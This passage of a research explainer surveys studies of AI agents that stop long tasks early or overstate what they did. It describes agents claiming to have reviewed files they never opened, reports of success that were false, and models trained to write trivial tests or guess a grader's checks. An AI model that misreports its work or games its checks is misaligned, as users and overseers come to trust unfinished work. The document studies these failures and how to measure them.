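The guide is good evidence that these stops happen, since Anthropic has no commercial reason to invent a fault in its own product, but it is weaker evidence of how rare they are. Anthropic's guides to two later models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, still include instructions for developers on handling these stops.

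### Is early stopping becoming less common?

Comparing these figures by date can suggest either improvement or decline, depending on the models chosen. Qwen appears to have improved greatly, since Qwen3-Thinking either terminated early or never finished in 95% of its runs in the 2025 study, and Qwen3.7-Max terminated prematurely in 23% of its runs in the 2026 one. The same comparison makes Claude appear to have worsened, from about 2% with Sonnet 4 to 6% with Sonnet 5.

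Neither comparison is sound. The 2025 figures count rounds and finish calls on coding tasks, mostly in OpenHands, while the 2026 figures come from a judge's reading of research runs in other harnesses. A model could get 0% on the first measure and a high rate on the second without any change in its behaviour.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. GPT-5 came out after Claude Sonnet 4 but ended far more runs without finishing, so a newer model isn't always more persistent. Aider found something similar when it tested successive versions of GPT-4 Turbo on the same refactoring tasks. The 2026 study shows that models from that year still stopped early, some several times as often as others in the same harness. It didn't test Opus 5 as a research agent, or Fable 5 at all, so its results neither confirm nor refute what Anthropic says about them.

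Tasks are also getting longer, which can hide real improvement. Take the earlier illustration, in which a model has a fixed chance of wrongly stopping at each natural stopping point. With a 1% chance and 20 such points, it gets to the end about 82% of the time. Now suppose that a later model has only a 0.25% chance, but users give it tasks with 80 stopping points:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.9975⁸⁰ ≈ 0.82

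The new model is a quarter as likely to stop at any given point, but its users still find as many jobs unfinished in the morning.

To measure a trend, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same tasks in the same harness and compare what each left undone. NL2Repo-Bench already has most of what this requires. Its annotators wrote the descriptions with the help of a script that listed every function and class in the original libraries. A similar script could look for missing or empty functions in each agent's finished library, much as Aider did for its refactoring tasks. This would replace the 100-round cut-off with a direct count of missing work.

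## Do agents do part of a task and report the whole?

An agent that migrates three of five endpoints and says so has stopped early, but its user knows what is left. If it reports all five as done, the user won't know to finish the other two. Measuring how often this happens requires a record of what the agent did as well as its final message. Tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files suit this well, because a log can record which files it opened.

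### Unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review tasks, a set they call OverclaimBench. In each task, the agent gets a folder of files and has to write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of a cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
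- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work, drawn from its backlog (519 files)

The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review. All the tools worked, and the largest folder filled 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Those models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model tried each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

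A file counted as opened if a tool result showed the agent at least one line found in no other file. This is lenient, since seeing only the top of a file can be enough. When an agent had left files unopened, an AI judge compared its final message and saved report with the list of those files and decided whether the agent had claimed a full review, said nothing about the gap, or admitted it. Over eight repeats, the judge gave the same label every time for 91% of these runs, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

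Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. They didn't disclose this in about four out of five of those runs, so roughly 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. The last three columns of the table below are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
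| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
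| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

No model opened every file in even half of its runs. Grok 4.6 made false claims far less often than the other models, but it usually didn't mention that it had left files unopened, so a user who reads its brief is hardly better informed. The GPT-5.6 models admitted gaps least often, but they ran in Codex, so the harness may be partly responsible. Opus 5 admitted gaps more than twice as often as Sonnet 5, although both ran in Claude Code.

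In the most extreme case, Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra misled its user without making a false statement. It wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what the file contains. Opus 5, in one of its better runs, said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

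Leaving a file unopened isn't always premature completion. A person planning a team's work from 519 documents might sensibly search for urgent items and skip the rest. The 67.9% therefore includes some runs in which the agent took a reasonable shortcut, though it would still be wrong for an agent to claim it had read the files it skipped.

### What the misleading reports hid

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to see it and 2% of the time when they hadn't, so the extra misses came from skipped reading, not from the false claim. The false claim is harmful because a user who believes it has no reason to look again.

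Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, at 77%, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. The mix of tasks may affect the other percentages too, so the ratio between 58% and 32% is only a rough guide to how much an overclaim hides.

Some agents approved a flawed proof after reading it. They restated the faulty step in its correct form, without marking the change, and reported that they had checked every line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the proof it was given.

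They also tested whether sharing out the reading helps. Six of the models did another 1,200 runs of the tasks, half with an instruction to use subagents (agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the work) and half with an instruction not to. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of defects reported rose from 50% to 70%.

However, among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. But the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. This figure is more useful to a user, who can't tell in advance which reviews will be incomplete.

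One result from this experiment suggests that agents could have done more of the work in the main test. Opus 5 left files unopened in 61 of 100 runs in the main test, but in only 28 of 100 when subagents were forbidden, even though it had never used them. The ban included an instruction to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself", which may have caused the improvement. These were separate batches of runs, so something else may also have differed.

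The 67.9% is not a rate for everyday work. The researchers chose large, nested folders partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. There are only five tasks. An agent that suspects a test may also behave differently. The researchers reran eight runs that had delivered no review. Most of them had stopped mid-task with a message that work was still under way, and these stops don't appear in the table.

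### Reports in real projects

Two studies of real coding sessions found very different rates of misreporting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and agents, against the record of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or unsupported. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* puts the rate of severe misrepresentation of success at around 2% across 8,600 sessions.

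Both figures can be right because they count different things. Yang and colleagues count a report if any claim in it goes further than the evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true, so longer reports are more likely to be counted. Transluce counts only severe cases, such as an agent falsely claiming that a review agent approved its work. Yang and colleagues' figure is more useful for deciding whether to check a report, while Transluce's is closer to the rate of serious deception.

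Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, the agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The same errors came back, and the agent then found that the new code had discarded every command because each began with a comment. The agent had edited the code but hadn't checked that the edit worked. Sorting out such a claim took 4.3 further user messages on average and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

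### Why long lists lose items

An agent can leave out part of a long task even if it handles each item well. If it has a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it meets all of them 90% of the time when there are five (0.98⁵), but only 36% of the time when there are 50 (0.98⁵⁰). On average it would miss just one of the 50, which is hard to notice because a summary that lists 49 finished items looks much like one that lists 50. The user has to go through the original request to find the missing one.

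In practice, an agent's omissions aren't independent of each other. In the OverclaimBench runs without subagents, agents opened 87% of the files on average, and they opened every file in 43% of the runs. If they had skipped each file independently at that average rate, the chance of opening every file would be less than one in a million, even for a task with only 100 files. Differences between models and tasks explain some of the gap, but agents also seem to skip files in groups. In one infrastructure review, Fable 5 left 22 files unopened, all in the parts that dealt with monitoring, costs, domain names and scaling.

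When an agent skips requirements in groups, more runs are complete than the calculation predicts for the same average, but the incomplete runs miss more requirements. The calculation could also be too optimistic, because it assumes a 98% chance of meeting each requirement however long the list is. An agent with 50 requirements to track may handle each one less reliably than an agent with five.

### Checking claims against tool results

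Anthropic recommends instructing Claude Fable 5, on long runs, to compare each claim with a tool result from the same session before reporting progress, and to disclose any steps it skipped and anything it hasn't verified. In the company's own tests, this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to produce them.

Anthropic's instruction plausibly works, because it directs the model to use the tool results, which are usually still in context when it writes its report. To follow it, an agent about to write that it read 100 files would have to find 100 results. But the evidence comes from the developer, which doesn't give rates, the number of tasks or a definition of a fabricated report. In OverclaimBench, where the prompts asked agents to describe the scope of their review, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Running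 the same tasks with Anthropic's instruction added would be an inexpensive independent test.

Even if the instruction works perfectly, it may make the agent's report accurate without getting the agent to finish the task. An agent that has opened 41 of 100 files can comply by saying that it opened only 41. That's much better than a false claim, but it still leaves 59 files unread.

### Is overselling a form of misalignment?

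Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that overselling work and stopping early show that AI systems are misaligned in the everyday sense of not really trying to do what they are supposed to do. His evidence comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision.

In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can put one job on hold while it works on another, and to let users interrupt the program. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model didn't add a way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.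 When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to make its work look good, sometimes in ways that make the work worse. He suspects that training rewards this on tasks that are hard to check. He thinks the behaviour comes from a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, not from a plan or deliberate sabotage.

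Three of his observations support his view. The models tended to skip the parts that were difficult and hard to check, a pattern that random slips wouldn't produce. They gave false excuses, such as a lack of time when there was no time limit. And when he asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't, so the information seems to have been available when they wrote the report.

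Greenblatt acknowledges that he often can't tell whether a failure comes from misalignment or lack of ability, and that he uses the models for harder and less typical work than most people do. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window was full, which may have been an attempt to finish before it ran out of room. He also warns that a model's account of its own motives may be little better evidence than another model's reading of the transcript. He gives few counts, so his post is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

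The same behaviour has at least three other possible explanations. One is that the agent loses track of what it has done. When a session gets long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes how this can turn passing terminal output into "confirmed" results that nobody confirmed. The agent may then report a false result by mistake, because the summary is its only record of the earlier work. This explanation fits very long sessions best. It fits Sonnet 5's run on the proofs poorly, because the agent could not have lost track of 239 readings that never took place.

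Alternatively, models may be imitating human reports. People usually write "I reviewed all the files" after doing so, and a model trained on such text may produce the sentence because reports usually include it at that point. The agents that described a faulty proof as the correct one may have done something similar.

The third explanation is ordinary error. The agent with the database problem may have misjudged its own code. If so, more capable models should make fewer such mistakes. But Smyth and colleagues found no sign that the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were less misleading about incomplete reviews. This counts against ability alone solving the problem, though they tested only three models in each family.

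In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that early stopping would decline than that overselling would.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These readings predict different things, and a few experiments could separate them:

- **Ask the agent what it skipped.** If it can name the unopened files straight after claiming to have read everything, it hadn't lost track of them. Researchers would have to ask the same question after complete runs, because a model may take the question as a hint and confess to gaps that don't exist.
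- **Count mistakes in both directions.** Ordinary error should sometimes make an agent report less than it did. Apparent-success-seeking should rarely do so. OverclaimBench can't show this, because it labels every run that opened all the files as complete, whatever the agent wrote about it.
- **Announce a check.** Tell some agents that a program will compare their report with the log, and tell others only to be careful. If the announcement reduces false claims much more than the reminder does, the agents are responding to the risk of being caught. Imitation and lost state predict little difference between the two groups.
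- **Change the form of the report.** Ask for a table with one quoted line from each file in place of a summary. If models are mainly repeating stock phrases, most false claims should disappear, and the agent should leave blank rows for files it never opened. An agent trying to look successful has a reason to fill them with invented quotations.
- **Change what a test covers.** Give agents the same set of requirements, but vary which ones have an automated test. Greenblatt's account predicts that agents will more often skip a requirement when nothing tests it. Agents that merely forget items should skip it equally often in both versions, provided they can't use the test as a reminder.

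## Do length penalties and short training episodes teach a model to stop early?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is called an episode. A grader scores each episode, and training makes the choices in the better ones more likely. Long episodes are slow and expensive, so developers often limit them. They may apply a length penalty, which lowers the score as an episode uses more tokens or steps, or they may cut off every episode after a fixed number of steps. In principle, either method could teach a model to quit before the work is done.

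### When another step costs more than it adds

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*(*n*) if it works for *n* steps. Success earns one point, failure earns nothing, and each step subtracts λ points, so the expected score is *p*(*n*) − λ*n*. An agent that maximises this score stops when one more step would raise its chance of success by less than λ.

A simple curve shows the consequences. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real model:

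*p*(*n*) = 1 − e^(−*n*/τ)

The number τ stands for how slow the task is. The agent has a 63% chance of success after τ steps and a 95% chance after 3τ. At step *n*, one more step adds about e^(−*n*/τ)/τ. Setting this equal to λ gives the stopping point *N* and the chance of success there:

*N* = τ × ln(1/(λτ)) and *p*(*N*) = 1 − λτ

This holds as long as λτ is below 1. Above that, even the first step adds less to the score than the penalty subtracts, so the agent scores best by doing nothing.

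If λ is 0.005, 100 steps subtract half a point. On a task with τ = 10, the agent stops near step 30 with a 95% chance of success. With τ = 50, it stops near step 69 with a 75% chance. With τ = 200, it never starts. A developer who tried this penalty only on short tasks would see almost no harm and miss the failures on long ones.

A developer could apply the penalty only to successful runs, which changes the expected score to *p*(*n*) × (1 − λ*n*). The developer could also discount the reward, so that a success after *n* steps is worth e^(−0.005*n*) points, or about 0.5% less for each step.

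| τ | Every run pays | Only successful runs pay | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | step 30, 95% | step 29, 94% | step 30, 95% |
| 50 | step 69, 75% | step 65, 73% | step 80, 80% |
| 200 | never starts | step 89, 36% | step 139, 50% |

When failure carries no penalty, the agent attempts the long task but gives up far too soon. It would have had a 95% chance of success with 600 steps.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of the same problem in reasoning models. A model penalized for every step may end its response early instead of solving the problem, and no single penalty suits problems that need different lengths. The paper favors discounting, which also does better in the table. But in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), discounting the reward for correct answers more strongly made a model quickly give up on approaches that didn't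 seem to work immediately.

The illustration assumes that the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded. If it could, then with τ = 50 each further step would give an unfinished run about a 2% chance of success for a 0.5% penalty, so the agent would do best to continue until it finished. With τ = 200 the chance is only about 0.5%, so being able to tell would barely help.

τ also depends on the model, because a weaker one needs more steps for the same task. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a case that resembles this. Its researchers trained models to compute the product of a list of inputs and tried one length penalty on two saved versions. The later version, which could already give correct answers of medium length, became both accurate and fast. Training failed on the earlier version.

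### Learning from quick failures

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, a length penalty can put the shorter ones above that average, so training can reinforce giving up early.

Suppose all eight attempts at a hard task fail. Without a length penalty, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of λ = 0.005 per step, an attempt that quit after 10 steps scores −0.05 and one that worked for 100 steps scores −0.5. The quick failure is likely to score above the group's average, so training makes quitting more likely. Groups in which every attempt fails are most common on the hardest tasks, and long tasks are often hard.

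There are at least two ways to avoid this. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discards any group of attempts that are all correct or all incorrect. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes varying the length penalty with difficulty. It penalizes correct answers to easy questions for their length, but applies either no penalty or only DAPO's to hard questions.

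### Two penalties for long answers

Real penalties are usually gentler than a fixed price per step. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, gives a formula that compares several answers to the same problem. For each answer, let

*s* = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct answer receives *s*, and a wrong answer receives the smaller of *s* and 0. If all the answers have the same length, they all receive 0. The Kimi Team multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the score for correctness.

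Among correct answers, the shortest gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. If three wrong answers are 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens long, the first two receive 0 and the third loses 0.5. The formula therefore discourages the longest wrong answer but doesn't favor 2,000 tokens over 6,000. Unlike in the illustration, a problem that needs long answers isn't at a disadvantage to one that needs short answers, because the formula compares answers to the same problem.

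The Kimi Team introduced the penalty because answers were growing much longer during training. It could slow learning in early experiments, so the team first trained without it. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports higher accuracy with a formula that rewards brevity only in correct answers than with the Kimi Team's.

DAPO's penalty applies only near a ceiling. With *L* for the maximum length and *C* for a buffer just below it, an answer receives:

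- 0 if its length is at most *L* − *C*
- (*L* − *C* − length) / *C* if its length is between *L* − *C* and *L*
- −1 if it is longer than *L*

The researchers set *L* to 20,480 tokens and *C* to 4,096, so the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5. An attempt that reaches the ceiling without an answer scores −2, while a short wrong answer scores only −1, so a model close to the ceiling does better to guess than to keep working. The researchers caution that punishing cut-off answers can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long.

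The evidence on whether this penalty helps is mixed. When the DAPO researchers added it to their recipe, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 38 to 41. *VL Norm* (2025) tested the penalty on arithmetic puzzles and found that it produced the shortest responses of the methods compared and limited both exploration and performance. That test used a buffer of 2,048 tokens and a much smaller model than DAPO's.

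The effect of a length penalty also depends on its strength. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that at a strength of 1.0, its own penalty made answers much shorter but left little improvement over the original model. At 0.33, it still shortened answers substantially and kept most of the improvement.

### Budgets for agents

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) applied penalties to agents that work through many steps. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models, mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests by writing Python code. Each task came with a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget throughout.

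The researchers compared ten ways to include the budget in the reward. In the table below, *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The last column shows how far each method fell short, on average, of the best method at each budget, measured by the share of tasks solved within budget.

| Method | Reward within budget | Reward over budget | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | *R* | *R* minus up to 0.5 for overrunning and up to 0.5 for the size of the overrun | 2.9 |
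| Gate | *R* | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | *R* minus a charge that grows from the first step | the same charge, still growing | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | *R* | −1 | 6.0 |
| Trunc | *R* | none, because the run ends at the budget | 7.6 |

Gate and Gate-Neg differ only in the score for running over budget, which is 0 under Gate and −1 under Gate-Neg, but only Gate-Neg can make stopping early the better choice. Suppose an agent can stop for 0 points or use its remaining budget on one last try, which succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise runs over. Under Gate, the try is worth *q* points on average, so it always beats stopping. Under Gate-Neg, it is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, so it beats stopping only if *q* is above one half. An agent with a 40% chance of finishing would therefore score higher on average by stopping.

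The results fit this calculation. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty may make an agent hesitate as it nears the limit. However, an agent that quits immediately also stays within budget, and neither measure distinguishes agents that gave up with budget left from those that tried everything and failed.

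Linear-Cost penalizes every step, much like the illustration, yet it did fairly well. One likely reason is that the penalty depends on the fraction of the budget used, so each step is penalized less when the budget is larger. The tasks were also short, with a maximum budget of 29 steps in training, so the results don't show how these rewards affect behavior on tasks that need hundreds of steps.

A penalty can also make an agent more efficient without making it skip work. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained with Gate or Dual made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step at any budget. So shorter runs aren't evidence of unfinished work. But when the researchers counted every success, including those over budget, agents that used more steps generally solved more tasks.

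### A bias towards longer failures

One common feature of training tends instead to make wrong answers longer. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. Suppose two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, are both one unit below the group's average. Each token in the short answer then receives a push of −0.01, while each token in the long one receives only −0.001. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces short ones more strongly.

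Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version that removes the division. They found the same division in popular open-source code for PPO, an older training method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes much of the growth in answer length to training on incorrect answers.

The effect may be small. In a test on 100 grade-school maths questions in *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO, while correct ones stayed at about 212. With so few questions, a handful of long answers could account for the difference. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a related method. According to the paper, the bias shortens answers when a model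 is mostly right and lengthens them when it is mostly wrong.

On long agent tasks, where failure is common, this bias should therefore discourage the model from quitting early. It may not lead to more finished work, because the model can lengthen a failed attempt by repeating itself. Still, if a developer removes the bias but keeps a length penalty, the penalty may have a stronger effect. Lamb and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, which removes this bias, so it can't have hidden the effects of their penalties.

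### When training episodes are too short

A limit on steps can cause early stopping even without a length penalty. If every training episode ends by step 30, the model gets no practice at step 31 or beyond. It might stop there, repeat itself or carry on sensibly, depending on how well what it learned transfers to longer runs. The limit also affects which attempts earn a reward. In the illustration with τ = 200, only 14% of attempts would succeed within 30 steps, so every success the model learned from would be at most 30 steps long.

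In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use websites, with training episodes limited to 5, 10 or 20 steps. They used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services. In testing, all the agents could take up to 30 steps.

The agent with the 5-step limit learned quickly, then got worse with further training. In testing, it often stopped too early even though it had plenty of steps left. This is the closest match to premature completion, but the limit was too short for most WebArena tasks, which need about six steps. Shen and colleagues also point out that fewer attempts succeeded within five steps, so the agent had much less to learn from. That could explain some of the decline in its scores.

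Training with long episodes from the start didn't work well either. The agent with the 20-step limit took more steps but learned slowly, and at first it treated actions such as clicking random links as useful. When a run of 20 steps succeeds, training reinforces all 20, including those that contributed nothing.

The researchers therefore raised the limit during training, from 10 steps to 20 and then 30. They tested this in larger experiments on WebArena and on WebVoyager, which uses real websites:

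| Training | WebVoyager tasks solved | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, the agent with the 10-step limit used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. The agent with the rising limit first used fewer steps, then more. The 30-step agent took many more steps but did worse than the untrained model, so taking more steps isn't enough to improve performance.

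Even the best of these agents sometimes submitted work that it had recognised as wrong. In one case, the agent had to find a code repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, noted that it didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. The rising limit had let the agent search for longer, but the reward depended only on the final result, and how well a grader checks that result is a separate problem.

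In 2026, Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a budget during training. Trunc ended each run at the budget, while Gate let the run continue but gave it no reward if it went over. Agents trained with Gate solved more tasks within budget than those trained with Trunc. Lamb and colleagues' explanation is that Gate lets the agent learn that steps beyond the limit earn nothing, whereas under Trunc those steps never enter the training data.

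### Short examples, short answers

An earlier version of this problem appeared in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating example answers. *LongWriter* (2024) found that the models it tested could write no more than about 2,000 words in one answer, even when asked for more. The researchers confirmed that an external token limit was not cutting the answers off.

They then trained GLM-4-9B, a small open model, on three versions of the same examples, each with a different limit on answer length. The versions kept 72%, 98% and 99.9% of the original examples, and the resulting models' longest answers were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Going from the second version to the third added less than 2% of the examples but doubled the maximum length, so the increase must have come mainly from seeing long answers rather than from having more data. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output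 from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) notes that answers of more than 2,000 words made up only about 0.1% of chat training data.

This could explain why a model in 2024 wrote a short report when a user asked for a long one. It doesn't explain the late 2023 complaint about a 120-cell table, which was well within the length that models could produce. The result is also about single answers, whereas an agent can write very little at each step and still work for hours. A limit on the length of one answer therefore doesn't necessarily limit how much work an agent can do.

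### From research models to products

Most of these experiments used small models trained for the purpose, but developers use similar penalties in their products. According to Lamb and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a penalty that grows with usage, and Kimi K3 with one that applies once an agent exceeds its limit. They report that Kimi K3's developers trained a separate version for each effort level, then combined them into one model. Kimi offers K3 through its website, its coding product and its API.

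Neither penalty has been shown to make these models stop early. Neither Fei and colleagues nor Smyth and colleagues tested Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in their studies of early stopping and incomplete reviews. Short episodes may also be less of a problem for newer models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training on sequences of up to a million tokens, including very long sequences for a substantial share of both early and later training. Those sequences are far longer than the 5-step episodes on which Shen and colleagues trained the agent that quit early in testing. However, training on long sequences doesn't guarantee that the grader rewarded finishing all the work.

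Users' reports can't settle the question either. Greenblatt found that Claude models sometimes blamed a lack of time when they had no time limit. Training under budgets could cause this, but so could training on text in which people make excuses. To find out whether the penalty is responsible, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and count what each leaves undone on tasks much longer than those in training. Outside researchers can't run this comparison on Kimi K3 even with its published weights, because they would also need a copy trained without the penalty.

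## Do weak graders teach a model to do just enough?

A grader that checks only part of a task gives an agent the same score whether or not it does the rest. This can reward the agent for a partial job even without a length penalty, which lowers the score for extra work.

### Ten requirements, three checks

Take a task with ten requirements and a grader that checks three of them. An attempt passes only if it meets all three. If the grader draws the three at random each time, an agent that meets *k* requirements passes with probability

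*k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2) / 720

If the grader always checks the same three, an agent that does those passes every time, whatever else it leaves out.

| Requirements met | Pass rate, three random checks | Pass rate, same three checks (all met) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 8% | 100% |
| 8 | 47% | 100% |
| 9 | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Predictable checks do more harm than sparse ones. Both graders check 30% of the work, but meeting the tenth requirement raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points when the checks are random, while meeting the last seven has no effect on it when the checks are fixed.

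Fixed checks alone give an agent no reason to stop at three requirements, since completing three scores the same as completing all ten. A length penalty gives it one. If the penalty deducts 0.05 points for the steps each requirement takes, completing three scores 0.85 and completing ten scores 0.50. With random checks and the same penalty, completing ten still scores 0.50, but completing nine averages 0.25 and completing three averages below zero, so the agent does best by completing all ten.

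In real training the tasks vary, so a model can't memorize which three requirements are checked, but it can learn what kinds of requirements graders tend to check. Suppose it meets five requirements that look likely to be checked, and each checked requirement has an independent 90% chance of being among them. It then passes 73% of the time (0.9³), slightly more often than an agent that meets nine out of ten requirements under random checks.

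Automatic tests leave out much of what people want from code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, because its test coverage, formatting or general quality was poor. A grader that tested only whether the code worked would have given this code full marks.

### Fu's report from training

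In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports seeing something like this while training and evaluating large agents with reinforcement learning. An agent would speculate in its reasoning about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, then write a couple of easy tests, pass them and declare the task done, leaving edge cases uncovered and the real requirement unmet. Agents doing office work similarly guessed roughly what the user expected and handed over something barely acceptable after very few steps.

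Fu first thought this was reward hacking, then changed his mind. The agents imagined a grader and did only what they thought it would accept. They didn't rewrite tests so that they always passed, hardcode the expected answers, exit the program early or tamper with the reward, so monitors that search transcripts for the usual forms of cheating would find nothing.

He adds that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. He gives no rates, model names or sizes, so this is a practitioner's report without published data. It's plausible that a larger model guesses better. But the training measurements he cites follow a single model over time, and NL2Repo-Bench found that a thinking model stopped sooner than its non-thinking version, so neither tests the effect of size.

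### Easy tests that pay off

Fu's clearest example comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in which a small Gemini model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the code, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the code passed.

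With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct and nearly useless. For a function that finds duplicates in a list, the result might look like this:

```python
def duplicates(items):
    return []

assert duplicates([1, 2, 3]) == []
assert duplicates(["a", "b"]) == []
```

The training score was high, but the code did badly on better, held-back tests. The researchers also trained a version in which the test-writing step earned only its own reward, with no credit for the code's later success. That version scored lower in training and higher on the held-back tests. Both versions used the same graders, so the difference must come from whether writing easy tests could earn reward later.

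This is good evidence that a gap in a grader can teach a model to do less than the task requires. But the setting was artificial. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways. The model's own tests also determined its score. Fu doesn't say that his agents' tests did, and if they didn't, passing an easy test of their own would earn the agents no reward unless the real grader was just as easy.

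Farquhar and colleagues do call their result reward hacking, which they define as getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want if they understood it. By that definition, Fu's agents were reward hacking whenever they passed. His distinction is still useful to anyone building a monitor, because easy tests look much more like ordinary work than a deleted test does.

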